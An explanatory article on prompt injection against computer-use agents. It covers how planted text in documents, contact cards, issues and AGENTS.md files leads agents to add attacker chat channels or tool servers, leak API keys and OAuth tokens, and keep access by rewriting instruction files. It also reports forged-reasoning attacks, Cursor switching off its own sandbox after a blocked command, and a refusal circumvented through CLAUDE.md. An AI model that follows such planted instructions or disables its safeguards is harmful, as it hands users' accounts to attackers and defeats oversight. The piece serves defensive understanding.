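# Prompt injection against computer-use agents: malicious integrations and stolen API keys

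## What a computer-use agent can do, and what an attacker wants from it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer for a user by reading the screen, a web page or a file and then clicking, typing or running commands. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will read, so that it carries out the attacker's task alongside or instead of the user's. If the system is a chatbot that can only answer questions, the damage is mostly limited to a bad answer. An agent with access to a person's mail, code and cloud accounts can connect an attacker's service to those accounts, or send the attacker the secret strings that give access to them. Both kinds of damage can continue after the session ends.

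### The loop

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, breaks the agent's work into five steps. The software around the model captures a screenshot, the structure of a web page or other machine state. It combines this with the user's task, any stored memory and the history so far. The model reasons about what to do next. It outputs an action, such as a click or a line of text, and the software carries it out. The effect of the action becomes the next observation, and the loop repeats. In browsers, according to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), the loop ends when the task is complete, the agent can make no further progress or it decides to stop.

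Agents come in three common forms, which differ in what they observe and how they act. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a desktop agent as one that works from screenshots and moves the mouse and keyboard across applications and files. A browser agent also gets screenshots, plus the document object model (the browser's internal outline of a page), and acts through tools for navigating, entering text and managing tabs. A coding agent mainly reads code and terminal output, edits files and runs shell commands. However, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) treat all three as one category in *TClone*, and commercial products mix them. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can work through a spreadsheet in a desktop program and fill out a form on a website where the user is already signed in.

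Where the agent runs also matters. An endpoint agent runs on the user's own machine with the user's permissions. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, does this in its local mode, where it works directly across the user's files and apps, according to Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that Gemini instead browses and runs code by default in isolated virtual machines in the cloud. This keeps a hijacked agent away from the files on a laptop, but it protects online accounts less, since the agent in Google's example reads the user's email and opens a utility company's portal.

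### Already logged in

A credential is any secret that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password. A website would be unusable if it asked for a password at every click, and a program that runs overnight has nobody to type one, so both use data that stands in for the login. Three kinds of credential besides passwords come up constantly in these attacks, along with the connections they make possible.

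- A session cookie is a small piece of data that a website leaves in the browser after login. The browser returns it with each request, and the website treats whoever presents it as the person who logged in.
- An API key is a secret string that lets whoever holds it use a service as its owner. (An API, or application programming interface, is the entrance to a service for programs rather than people.) Keys often sit in settings files, where programs can find them.
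- An OAuth token is what an app receives after the user clicks "allow" on a consent screen. The recorded consent is an OAuth grant. The app uses the account through tokens and never learns the password.
- An integration is a lasting connection that lets another service, app, account or tool exchange data or commands with the user's agent or accounts. An app with an OAuth grant is one example. A tool server is another: a program that offers an agent extra tools, usually through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

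An agent that is already logged in works where these credentials are present. An attacker does not have to get past a login page, because the user has done so. Anthropic's browser agent reads, types and clicks "using your existing logins" (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). Since August 2026, it has been able to do this without the user approving each action. An automatic classifier checks the actions instead.

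Huang and colleagues call this condition ambient authority, an older security term. The agent inherits the privileges of the user or machine it controls, including browser cookies, API tokens, code repositories and SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers). They measured how far these privileges exceed what the work requires. On application tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, an ordinary machine exposed more than 400 system calls (requests programs can make to the operating system) and over 100,000 files. The agent used roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files. The team is promoting its own isolation system, but the gap is large enough that the exact figures hardly matter.

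Some vendors let users stop the agent from inheriting their logged-in sessions. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in the company's Atlas browser that keeps existing cookies away from the agent. In this mode, the agent can't do tasks that require the user's logins, such as answering their mail.

### Instructions from outsiders

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. He named it after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people now take the term to mean tricking a model into saying something embarrassing, which he calls jailbreaking and considers a separate problem. He says developers who confuse the two tend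 to dismiss prompt injection as someone else's public relations problem.

Research mostly classifies prompt injection by who the attacker is. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker in direct prompt injection as the end user, who types malicious instructions into the prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker owns or supplies third-party content that the agent processes for somebody else. Only the indirect form involves an honest user with valuable accounts.

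Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they wrote, researchers had assumed that the person prompting the model was the person attacking it. They saw that strangers could also attack a model through the web pages it retrieves or the email it reads. They tested this on a mock chat application, built on OpenAI models with tools for searching, reading pages, handling email and keeping notes, and on two real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot.

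After reading a page with planted instructions, Bing Chat persuaded a test user (one of the researchers, playing a journalist) to give a name, then offered a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. The planted text specified the goal, and the model worked out how to persuade the user. In the mock application, the model fetched new instructions from a stand-in for the attacker's server. In another trial, it copied planted text into its long-term notes, behaved normally after a reset, and came back under the attacker's control when the user asked it to read the notes. The attack on Copilot was weaker because the planted text lost much of its effect inside larger programs. These were proofs of concept, run against prepared content or the researchers' own test pages, so they show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work. The models are long obsolete, but data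 theft, remote control and persistence across sessions have remained concerns.

### The threat model

In a hypothetical case, Ines looks after the servers at a small software company. Her endpoint agent is signed in to her work mail, the company's code host, and the console for managing its cloud machines. A supplier sends a twelve-page document about changes to its service, and Ines asks the agent to summarise it. Somebody has added a passage meant for AI agents. The supplier may not know about it, because an intruder in its mail system or anyone with editing rights to a shared draft could have put it there.

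Ines is honest and has made a sensible request, but the attacker controls a few lines that the agent will read. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) specify that the attacker cannot alter the user's input, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the model's weights. Jones and colleagues set the same limits and assume that an attacker may control web pages, linked files, interface elements and the output of external tools. They also assume that the user stays logged in between tasks and that nothing narrows the agent's permissions to suit each task. Newer products sometimes do narrow permissions this way, but the one Ines uses does not.

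He and colleagues also give the attack a compact notation. Call the user's task $T_u$. At step $t$ the agent has a context $H_t$, made up of the task and all the actions $A$ and observations $O$ so far, and the model, written as a policy $\pi$, samples its next action from it:

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

Suppose the observation at step $t$ contains planted text, and call this observation $O'_t$. The next context is then $H'_{t+1}$, from which the same policy may produce an action $A'_{t+1}$ that advances a malicious task $T_m$ instead of $T_u$. Ines's request is still in the context, and the only difference is the planted text. The attack succeeds if the whole sequence of actions fulfils $T_m$, and the attack success rate in a test is the share of attempts that succeed. An attack can succeed even if the agent also completes $T_u$, so Ines may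 well receive an accurate summary.

It matters for defence whether $T_m$ needs tools that $T_u$ does not. Summarising a document doesn't require visiting the cloud console, so a step towards the console is out of place, and a defender could in principle block it. If Ines had asked the agent to summarise the document and email the summary to a colleague, an attacker could try to change the recipient or the contents using only a tool the task already needed. He et al. judge this second type of attack harder to stop.

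He and colleagues also exclude from their definition cases where the user has authorised the content to determine the action. If Ines had told the agent to carry out every step in the document, the attacker would only have to add a step, and the definition would not cover the attack. That exclusion is reasonable for a paper that measures one defence, but someone whose coding agent routinely follows other people's set-up guides is still exposed to such attacks.

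Attackers also differ in what they know. In the realistic case of He and colleagues, the attacker does not know the user's exact task, the agent's design or its defences, so has to write text that works across many situations. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises the attack against it. Most arguments about whether a defence works are about which of these two attackers the testers assumed.

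### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true" episode from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler had permission to write to its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for optional debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and it had no way to specify whether a given write should use the user's authority or its own.

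Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would then hand over a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not hand over a capability for it.

Ines's agent is in a similar position because it holds her authority and a stranger's text can influence how it uses that authority. It is unclear whether Hardy's kind of repair would work here. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The compiler received the file name through a separate, known input, so a programmer could attach the right permission to it. A language model receives the request and the document as a single text and does not firmly separate instructions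 from data. David C concludes that designers should expect some attacks to get through and limit what the system can then do. He measures the potential damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for one kind of damage, data theft. He argues that an agent is exposed when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Ines's agent has all three. The code host and the console hold private data, the document is untrusted, and the mail account can send to anyone. Email is the most obvious way to send stolen data out, but a web request, an image that loads from the attacker's server or a link that the user clicks can also carry it. Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination altogether.

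This works well as a guide to theft, but less well when the attacker wants to change something. To connect an outside app to Ines's mailbox, the agent needs to read the planted text and change a setting, but it doesn't need to read or send any private data itself. For this reason, the Rule of Two, a later design rule, counts changes of state alongside outside communication.

### Lasting access and stolen secrets

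So the attacker who wrote the extra passage in Ines's document may want either of two things.

An attacker may want new, lasting access. The agent might approve an OAuth grant for the attacker's app, invite an outside account to a code repository, or add a tool server to its own settings. This connection looks as though Ines set it up, and it can keep working after she closes the agent. An attacker may also want a copy of an existing secret, such as an API key in a settings file or a token on a page of the cloud console. The agent has to find the secret and get it to the attacker. The original stays in place, so nothing goes missing, and the copy works from the attacker's own machine until the secret expires or someone revokes it.

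Ordinary phishing pursues both aims by deceiving a person. A fake login page collects a password, and a misleading consent screen wins approval for a malicious app. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's comparison of injected instructions to phishing emails, which is fair as a description of how the attack is delivered. But phishing needs the victim to make a mistake, while an injection can succeed when Ines does nothing more than ask for a summary. If the agent approves the new app, she may never see the consent screen that might have made her hesitate. Phishing is also a poor way to get API keys, because people seldom type or remember them, whereas an agent with access to the right file can read them.

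Malware is a program that the attacker gets onto the victim's machine, and security software looks for such programs or for their behaviour. A hijacked agent is software that the user installed on purpose, and its normal work includes opening files, visiting settings pages and sending messages. Jones and colleagues point out that the services at the other end cannot reliably tell the agent's actions from the user's, so the logs appear to show Ines's ordinary activity. Malware that steals passwords usually has to run on the victim's computer, at least for a while. But the mail provider stores an OAuth grant in its own records, and the thief keeps a stolen key, so wiping Ines's laptop would remove neither.

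## How planted instructions reach the agent and why it follows them

The attacker's passage reached Ines's agent in a supplier's document, but a web page or a bug report would have worked equally well. The attacker only has to write somewhere the agent will later read, and an agent that handles many tasks reads from many places where strangers can write. These places differ in who has access to them and in whether the agent's software labels the text as external for the model.

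The software usually gives the warning by putting boundary lines around a fetched page's text and labeling the source as external before passing it to the model. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and command through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, does this. Its documentation page *Prompt injection* lists web pages, search results, emails, documents, attachments and pasted logs as possible carriers of hostile instructions.

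### Places where strangers can write

Web pages are the most open route because, although the owner controls most of a page, anyone who can post a comment or buy an advertisement controls part of it. According to *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of attacks on browser agents, planted content can enter through the page's text, the HTML behind it, the accessibility tree (an outline of the page for screen readers) or the rendered images. An agent that works from the HTML may therefore read text that a person looking at the page never sees. OpenClaw does put its markers around pages it fetches.

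Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, anyone with editing rights can change a shared document, and anyone who handles an attachment before it arrives can alter it. OpenClaw marks the text it extracts from attached documents. The owner can allow unmarked content from incoming Gmail through a setting, but the developers advise against this except for debugging. They also warn that mail and documents are untrusted even when they arrive through a system the owner controls, since the owner of the mailbox didn't write the mail.

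Some agents receive text only in screenshots. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition whose organisers built mock booking systems, moderation dashboards and approval pages for such agents. They placed the injections in sidebars, advertisements and other spots that an outsider might control. External text is hard to mark in a screenshot. The software can label the whole image as external, but the image may also show the user's own windows, and it contains no boundary between a real button and an advertisement that looks like one.

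Outsiders can usually file issues (bug reports and requests) and open pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in a public repository on a code host. An agent's software may even steer it toward this untrusted text. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* quotes the system prompt that Cursor, a coding agent, used around August 2025. According to the prompt, issues and pull requests contain useful information, and the model should "strongly prefer" pull requests to the raw change history. The quoted passage includes a warning that they might be out of date, but not that a stranger might have written them.

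Chat metadata, the labels around a message such as contact names, group names and channel topics, is easy to overlook because people don't usually think of these labels as messages. According to *CVE-2026-24764 Detail* (2026), a record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), OpenClaw could copy a Slack channel's topic and description into the system prompt. Anyone able to edit the topic could write into the part of the context that is supposed to take priority over the user's instructions. The developers fixed this in version 2026.2.3.

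Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, are text files that a coding agent reads when it starts and treats as guidance on how to work in a project. Anyone can edit them if the project's maintainers accept the change, and a developer who downloads a stranger's repository also gets the stranger's instruction file. Marking the file as untrusted would defeat its purpose, so someone has to review it, and any other project files that steer the agent, before the agent runs. The competition's organisers counted configuration files among the places an attacker could plausibly control.

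An attacker without access to such files can sometimes get the agent to write the standing instructions itself. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes a February demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which a web page led OpenClaw to run a script. The script planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts, which let the attacker send new commands from a remote server. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that an attacker may install a payload weeks before it takes effect. By then, the user may have no reason to connect the agent's behaviour with the page it read.

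### The contact card

*Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, by the security company Imperva, examines the data that the OpenClaw agent sent to its model. It reports that OpenClaw put web content inside untrusted-content markers but added shared contacts, vCards (a common file format for contact details) and location pins to the prompt as ordinary text. OpenClaw put a contact's name between delimiters that are also legal characters in a name, so the model had no reliable way to distinguish the end of the name from the start of an instruction.

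Anyone can create a contact whose name contains instructions for an agent. The attacker then has to get the victim to share the contact with the agent, for instance by suggesting that the agent look up the person's business. Messaging apps shorten long names, so the victim sees nothing odd. In Imperva's tests, which used a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers planted an instruction to download and run a script from a server they controlled. The script only created an empty file, to prove that it had run. The agent followed the instruction when it was in a contact name, the name field of a vCard or the label of a location pin, but not when the researchers hid a similar instruction in an image.

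Imperva's explanation is that models have trained on many images with hidden text but few poisoned contact cards. This is plausible, but the test can't rule out the simpler explanation that the contact name arrived as text in the middle of the user's own message, while the image was a separate object. Imperva gives no success rates, so the tests show that the attack can work but not how often.

OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.4.23 confirm the flaw. The developers moved the free text of contacts, vCards and locations out of the message and into a separate block of data labelled as untrusted. They did the same for group names and participant labels, which had been going into the system prompt in group chats. The notes rightly describe the change as "limiting" hidden injections rather than preventing them. Imperva saw similar handling in other assistants, which it did not name. It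 points out that there is no standard for turning messaging objects into text for a model, so each developer has to notice the problem separately.

### Why a marker is not enough

Even if OpenClaw marks everything that comes from outside, a marker helps only if the model gives it more weight than the text inside it, and the model receives both in one continuous stream.

Software divides that stream with role tags, which mark the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies. Web pages, files and command output arrive under a tool tag, and reasoning models have another tag for their own reasoning. Developers intend these roles to rank authority, so the system prompt outranks the user, and the model may use tool output as information but should never follow instructions in it. Boundary lines like OpenClaw's are extra text inside this scheme.

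An attacker may try to forge the tags. According to OpenClaw's documentation, some software for running models locally can convert a typed imitation of a role tag into a real one, so that a fetched page appears to start a new system message. OpenClaw therefore strips common imitations from outside content. Its developers say this closes one particular gap, and they tell users to keep their approval prompts and sandboxing (running the agent's commands in an isolated environment). Forged tags exploit a software bug, and software can filter them out. Models also follow planted text when every tag is genuine and in the right place, which is harder to explain.

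### The role-confusion hypothesis

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds. An attacker controls the style, the choice of words and any statement about who wrote the passage, and these count for more than its role tag. A model therefore gives a command on a web page the authority of a user's request if it sounds like one. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Two of the researchers are independent and the third works at MIT, so this evidence doesn't come from a company selling a defence.

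Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist a planted command. It could identify the text as coming from a web page and ignore any command in it, however the attacker phrased it. Or it could recognise the command as a familiar attack, such as a request to upload a file of secrets. Only the first ability would carry over to unfamiliar attacks. The researchers think current models rely mainly on the second, which would explain why they score well on known attacks but fail against people who keep trying new ones.

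To test this, they needed to measure which role a model assigns to a passage. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags of five different roles. They then ran the results through a model and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers with which it represents each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. From these numbers, a simple linear classifier learned to predict the tag. Because the wording was identical under all five tags, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tags themselves. For a token $t$ with hidden state $h_t$, it gives a probability for each role, and the authors call the probability of the user role "Userness":

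$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

They applied these "role probes" to user messages from 200 real conversations, using four models with public weights. Depending on the model, the messages' average Userness was between 84% and almost 100% in the correct user tags, and still between 76% and 88% in tool tags. If tags alone determined Userness, it would have been near zero in tool tags.

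The probes showed the same pattern for a model's own reasoning. In one conversation about growing tomatoes, the reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning with their proper tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation in user tags.

The position of text in the context can also outweigh its tag. In gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, untagged text at the very start of the context scored close to 100% as system text, while a genuine system prompt that began 100 tokens in scored about 5%. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests why a developer's warning about outside instructions may carry less authority than its tag implies.

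### The test with 100 web pages

The probes measure what happens inside a model. To test how an agent behaves, Ye and colleagues asked one to summarise a web page and gave it a command line and a workspace containing a .env file, where programs commonly keep API keys and passwords. In at least the run they reproduced, the user's request warned the agent not to carry out malicious commands from the page.

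Researchers made two versions of each of 100 Wikipedia pages. One version contained a fake user command to find the secret file and upload it to an outside server. The other contained a similar command plus a paragraph imitating the model's reasoning, ending with the conclusion that the upload was allowed. They call the second attack CoT Forgery, after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning. All the models tested came from OpenAI.

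| Text planted in the page | Runs in which the agent tried to send out the secrets |
|---|---|
| Fake user command | 0–2%, except 26% for gpt-oss-20b |
| Fake user command with forged reasoning | 56–70% across the models |

These figures count attempts to send out the file, including failed uploads. Another language model read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had made such an attempt. In the run that the paper reproduces, the agent first noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, then accepted the forged conclusion and went ahead.

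On average, the probes scored the planted command at 51% Userness and the forged paragraph at 84% as the model's own reasoning. The command mostly failed by itself, so sounding somewhat like the user was evidently not enough. Ye and colleagues suggest that adding the forged paragraph worked because the model treated the decision as one it had already considered and approved.

Further experiments with harmful chat requests support this. The style of an argument affected the success rate much more than its quality did. When the researchers replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt, the success rate hardly changed (60% against 63%). They then kept the arguments but rewrote them in ordinary prose, and success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing one two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning lowered the success rate from 61% to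 42%.

A follow-up tested the more common attack, a planted command without forged reasoning. The researchers wrote 212 frames for one fixed command. Some said the user had written it, some attributed it to a tool, and others gave no source. They ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the command's Userness was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

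Perhaps those frames were simply better attacks for some other reason. The authors checked this with a regression that also included the role each frame declared. With $p$ as the probability of success and $U$ as Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, they found

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + d$$

where $d$ is 0.84 if the frame declared the text to be the user's, −0.64 if it declared a tool and 0 for the model's own replies. A rise of ten percentage points in Userness therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, even between frames that declare the same role.

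The correlation is strong, but the 1,000 attempts used only one model, one command and ten web pages, and the probes covered only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. The forged-reasoning attack also worked on models from three other developers, with success rates between 74% and 92%. But the authors expect training to teach models to spot this forgery, so the 56–70% figure is a poor guide to how a current product would behave. The finding about perceived roles may hold for longer. Outsiders can't test it on the leading commercial models because they don't have access to those models' hidden states.

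### Instructions that look like work

The more an attack resembles ordinary work, the harder it is to train a model to recognise it without also making the model suspicious of legitimate requests. Users have good reasons to upload files, run commands and install software, and a model that treated every such request as suspicious would be a bad assistant. An attacker is therefore more likely to succeed by asking for something that the job normally includes.

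NVIDIA researchers showed this at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, using a made-up Python library called PyCronos. They aimed to run their own code on the machine of a developer who maintained it. They first filed an issue claiming that the library was broken on Windows and that a certain command would reproduce the error. The command downloaded and ran the attackers' program.

When a user asked Anthropic's demonstration agent for computer use to help with the open issues, the agent read the command from a screenshot and ran it, which gave the researchers remote control of the machine. Anthropic had released that agent with a warning about prompt injection and advice to run it only in isolation. Cursor read the same issue as text and refused to run the command, warning the user that it would fetch and run remote code. The two agents differed in more than how they read the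 issue, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

The researchers then removed the suspicious command from the text and hid the download inside a harmless-looking Python package. They opened a pull request that added the package to the project's dependencies (the outside code it needs to run). When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, it fetched the proposed changes and installed the dependencies to test them. Installing the package ran the hidden program, which again gave the researchers control of the machine. The researchers assumed that the user had let Cursor run commands without asking.

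The pull request didn't need to contain any unusual instructions for the agent. The harmful instruction was in the package's code, and the agent merely followed a normal reviewing routine, so this case is at the edge of prompt injection. It is also close to the case that He and colleagues consider hard to stop, where the attacker needs only the tools that the user's task already requires. A filter that looks for commands addressed to an AI would have found little in the pull request, and a rule against installing packages would also have prevented the agent from testing honest contributions.

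Unlike a crude command, then, an ordinary-looking step neither stands out from the user's task nor resembles the attacks in the model's training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, found a milder version of the effect in product recommendations, where a seller's planted text steered an agent's advice, which stayed relevant to the user's request. NVIDIA reports demonstrations without success rates, so its test supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

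The same pattern appeared when the security company Varonis tested an OpenClaw agent with a Gmail inbox full of invented business mail and mock secrets. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* describes how the agent responded to a casual email from "Dan" asking for staging credentials (the logins for a company's test systems) by forwarding cloud keys, database passwords and server access to an outside Gmail address. According to The Hacker News' *New attacks trick OpenClaw AI agent* (2026), a routine-sounding request also got it to send out a list of 247 fictitious customers. Yet the agent withheld real credentials from a phishing page and stopped at a malicious OAuth consent screen, where it could notice technical signs of fraud.

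Varonis, which sells data security, ran only four simulations. It classes such emails as "agent phishing" rather than prompt injection because they contain no hidden instructions, though the distinction matters little to the person whose agent sends out the keys. In both failed tests, the agent had been instructed to verify senders before acting, but it complied with requests from an outside address because they sounded like a colleague's.

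## How a hijacked agent adds a connection to its own settings

Each Varonis email got the attacker one batch of data. To get more, the attacker would have had to send another email and hope the agent complied again. If an agent can edit its own settings, one successful injection may be enough, because the injection can make the agent add a connection that later sessions will use without any further planted text.

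An ordinary injection lasts only as long as the context that contains it. When the session ends, the software discards the context, and the planted text goes with it unless the agent reads the same page again. Settings survive because the software loads them from files each time it starts. They determine who may send the agent commands, which tool servers it starts and what standing instructions it receives. Call these files $C$. In the notation used earlier, a new session for the user's task $T_u$ then begins with the context

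$$H_1 = (C, T_u)$$

If an injection leads the agent to replace its settings files $C$ with an altered version $C'$, every later session that loads those files starts from $(C', T_u)$, whatever the user's task $T_u$ is.

This makes a low attack success rate less comforting. Suppose an injection works in 5% of attempts and the agent reads 20 planted documents over several months. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, and one is all the attacker needs. (Real attempts are not fully independent. A model that resists a text once will probably resist the same text again, so the attacker would have to vary it.)

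A criminal case shows how much a standing file can change an agent's behaviour, although the attacker in that case was the agent's own operator. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish article about a 2026 report by the security company Check Point, describes how one person used Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first. The operator then put instructions for penetration testing (authorised break-in tests) into the CLAUDE.md file, and Claude followed them in every later session. Over 34 sessions, the operator typed 1,088 instructions, which led to 5,317 commands.

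An agent's settings can also control its safeguards. MITRE's review of four OpenClaw cases lists configuration changes among the common techniques. In one case, a researcher showed that a malicious link could change OpenClaw's settings so that it stopped asking for confirmation and ran commands outside its sandbox. That attack relied on a software flaw, but an agent may weaken its safeguards even without one. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test in which Cursor's sandbox blocked a planted command. The agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

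### A new chat channel in OpenClaw

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated the whole sequence in February 2026. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* starts with an employee who installs OpenClaw on a work computer and runs it on a leading model such as GPT-5.2. The employee connects it to the company's Slack workspace, to send it tasks, and to Google Workspace, so that it can read company mail, calendars and documents. OpenClaw suggests the Google connection early in its set-up, so the employee has done nothing unusual.

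The attacker prepares a bot on the messaging service Telegram and a document that begins with normal business text and contains an injection further down. When OpenClaw processes the document during a task for the employee, it also edits its own configuration to add the attacker's bot as a new chat channel and put the attacker's account on the list of people allowed to use it. The attacker then receives a message confirming that the channel works.

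The attacker no longer needs prompt injection. OpenClaw accepts commands through its chat channels, so it now treats a message from the attacker like one from the employee. Markers around outside text no longer help, because nothing identifies these messages as outside text. The company's administrators are also unlikely to notice the commands, because they bypass Slack and Google Workspace.

Zenity's researchers used the new channel to find files on the victim's machine, copy their contents to a server and delete the originals. They then used it to make their access harder to remove. At every interaction, OpenClaw loads into its context an instruction file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's identity and limits. The researchers had OpenClaw create a Windows scheduled task that rewrote SOUL.md every two minutes. The rewritten file directed the agent to fetch further instructions from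 an address the attacker controlled.

Removing the Telegram channel would therefore not have ended the attack. If someone had corrected SOUL.md by hand, the attacker's version would have been back within two minutes. Finally, the researchers told OpenClaw to install Sliver, a conventional remote-control program, after which they no longer needed the agent.

Zenity says the attack required no software vulnerability because each step used an intended function of OpenClaw. That seems right, and it means a conventional security patch would have had no single bug to fix. The evidence for how easily the attack works is weaker. Zenity withheld the injected text, which was responsible but prevents others from repeating the exact test. It also gives no success rate, and it publishes no results for different models to support its claim that changing the underlying model would make no material difference.

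Zenity calls the attack "zero-click", meaning the employee doesn't have to open a link or approve anything. The employee still has to give the agent a task that leads it to the document, but they installed the agent to read documents.

### What the holder of a chat channel can extract

Okta, which sells identity and login management, tested what an attacker could do with such a channel. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) assumes that a user has given OpenClaw full access to a computer, including Apple's Keychain, where macOS stores passwords and tokens. The user controls the agent through Telegram, and the attacker has taken over the user's Telegram account. This entry point differs from Zenity's, but it puts the attacker in the same position.

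The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and showed some caution about secrets. When the researchers asked it to retrieve an OAuth token but keep it out of the chat for safety, it praised the precaution and displayed the token in a terminal window on the computer's screen. The researchers then restarted the agent, which wiped its context, including the record of what the window contained. They asked for a screenshot of the desktop, and the agent posted one in the chat with the token visible.

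Neither request looked especially dangerous by itself. The agent would have had to connect the two to recognize the danger, and the attacker could erase the information it needed to do so. This agent had not been running long and had nothing in its long-term memory. Kirk and Daly point out that an attacker with this much control could alter or delete an older agent's memory files.

Other tests took less effort. When the researchers asked for the token that renews access to a test Gmail account, the agent supplied it, then warned that it should be revoked because it had appeared in Telegram. An agent on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an IT helpdesk administrator, fetched a Wi-Fi password from the Keychain and sent it through a Telegram bot. It could do this because the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some Keychain items.

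Okta describes individual conversations but gives no success rates. It also reports that Claude models often noticed and refused suspicious requests, especially repeated ones, and stayed wary for the rest of the conversation. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, Kirk says that an attacker has to work "long and slow". An attacker with a permanent channel can do this, and can restart an agent that has become suspicious, whereas someone who plants text in a document usually gets one try and doesn't see the reply.

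### The file in the Downloads folder

Zenity and Okta worked on their own machines, but in October 2026 Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported a similar attempt on a customer's computer. Its software had stopped a coding agent that was about to install function-color, a malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traces the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that the agent had started its session in that folder.

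Weizman and Samet attribute the danger to a combination of two ordinary behaviours. A coding agent reads the instruction file in the folder where it starts. A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and can choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems have long asked the user before running downloaded programs, but they don't ask before a program reads a text file.

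*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that BleepingComputer, a technology news site, tried the company's demonstration page, which delivered a harmless AGENTS.md file. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking and showed a download notification, while Brave asked for approval first. This confirms that a website can deliver such a file, but it doesn't test what an agent does with it.

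### Codex and the tool server

Weizman and Samet ran the attacker's file, which was meant for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, unchanged in an isolated virtual machine. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* explains that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and that Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

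The researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it an arbitrary task. Before starting, Codex added a tool server to its settings under a name that suggested project tools, then installed the package. Codex launches its tool servers automatically, so the new entry also gave the attacker a command that would run whenever Codex started. David reports that the file also contained an instruction to open a second Codex session with approval prompts and the sandbox switched off.

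The settings file applies to the whole machine, so a user who ran Codex once in Downloads and then returned to a well-kept project would start the attacker's tool server there too. VPNLab's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) points out that deleting the AGENTS.md file would not help, because the changed settings remain.

Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. In most of these, the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opened a calculator. They ran the real package once. The high rate is less surprising because the planted text resembled routine set-up work and sat in a file that Codex is designed to obey. According to Help Net Security, Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

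### Claude Code and the redirected traffic

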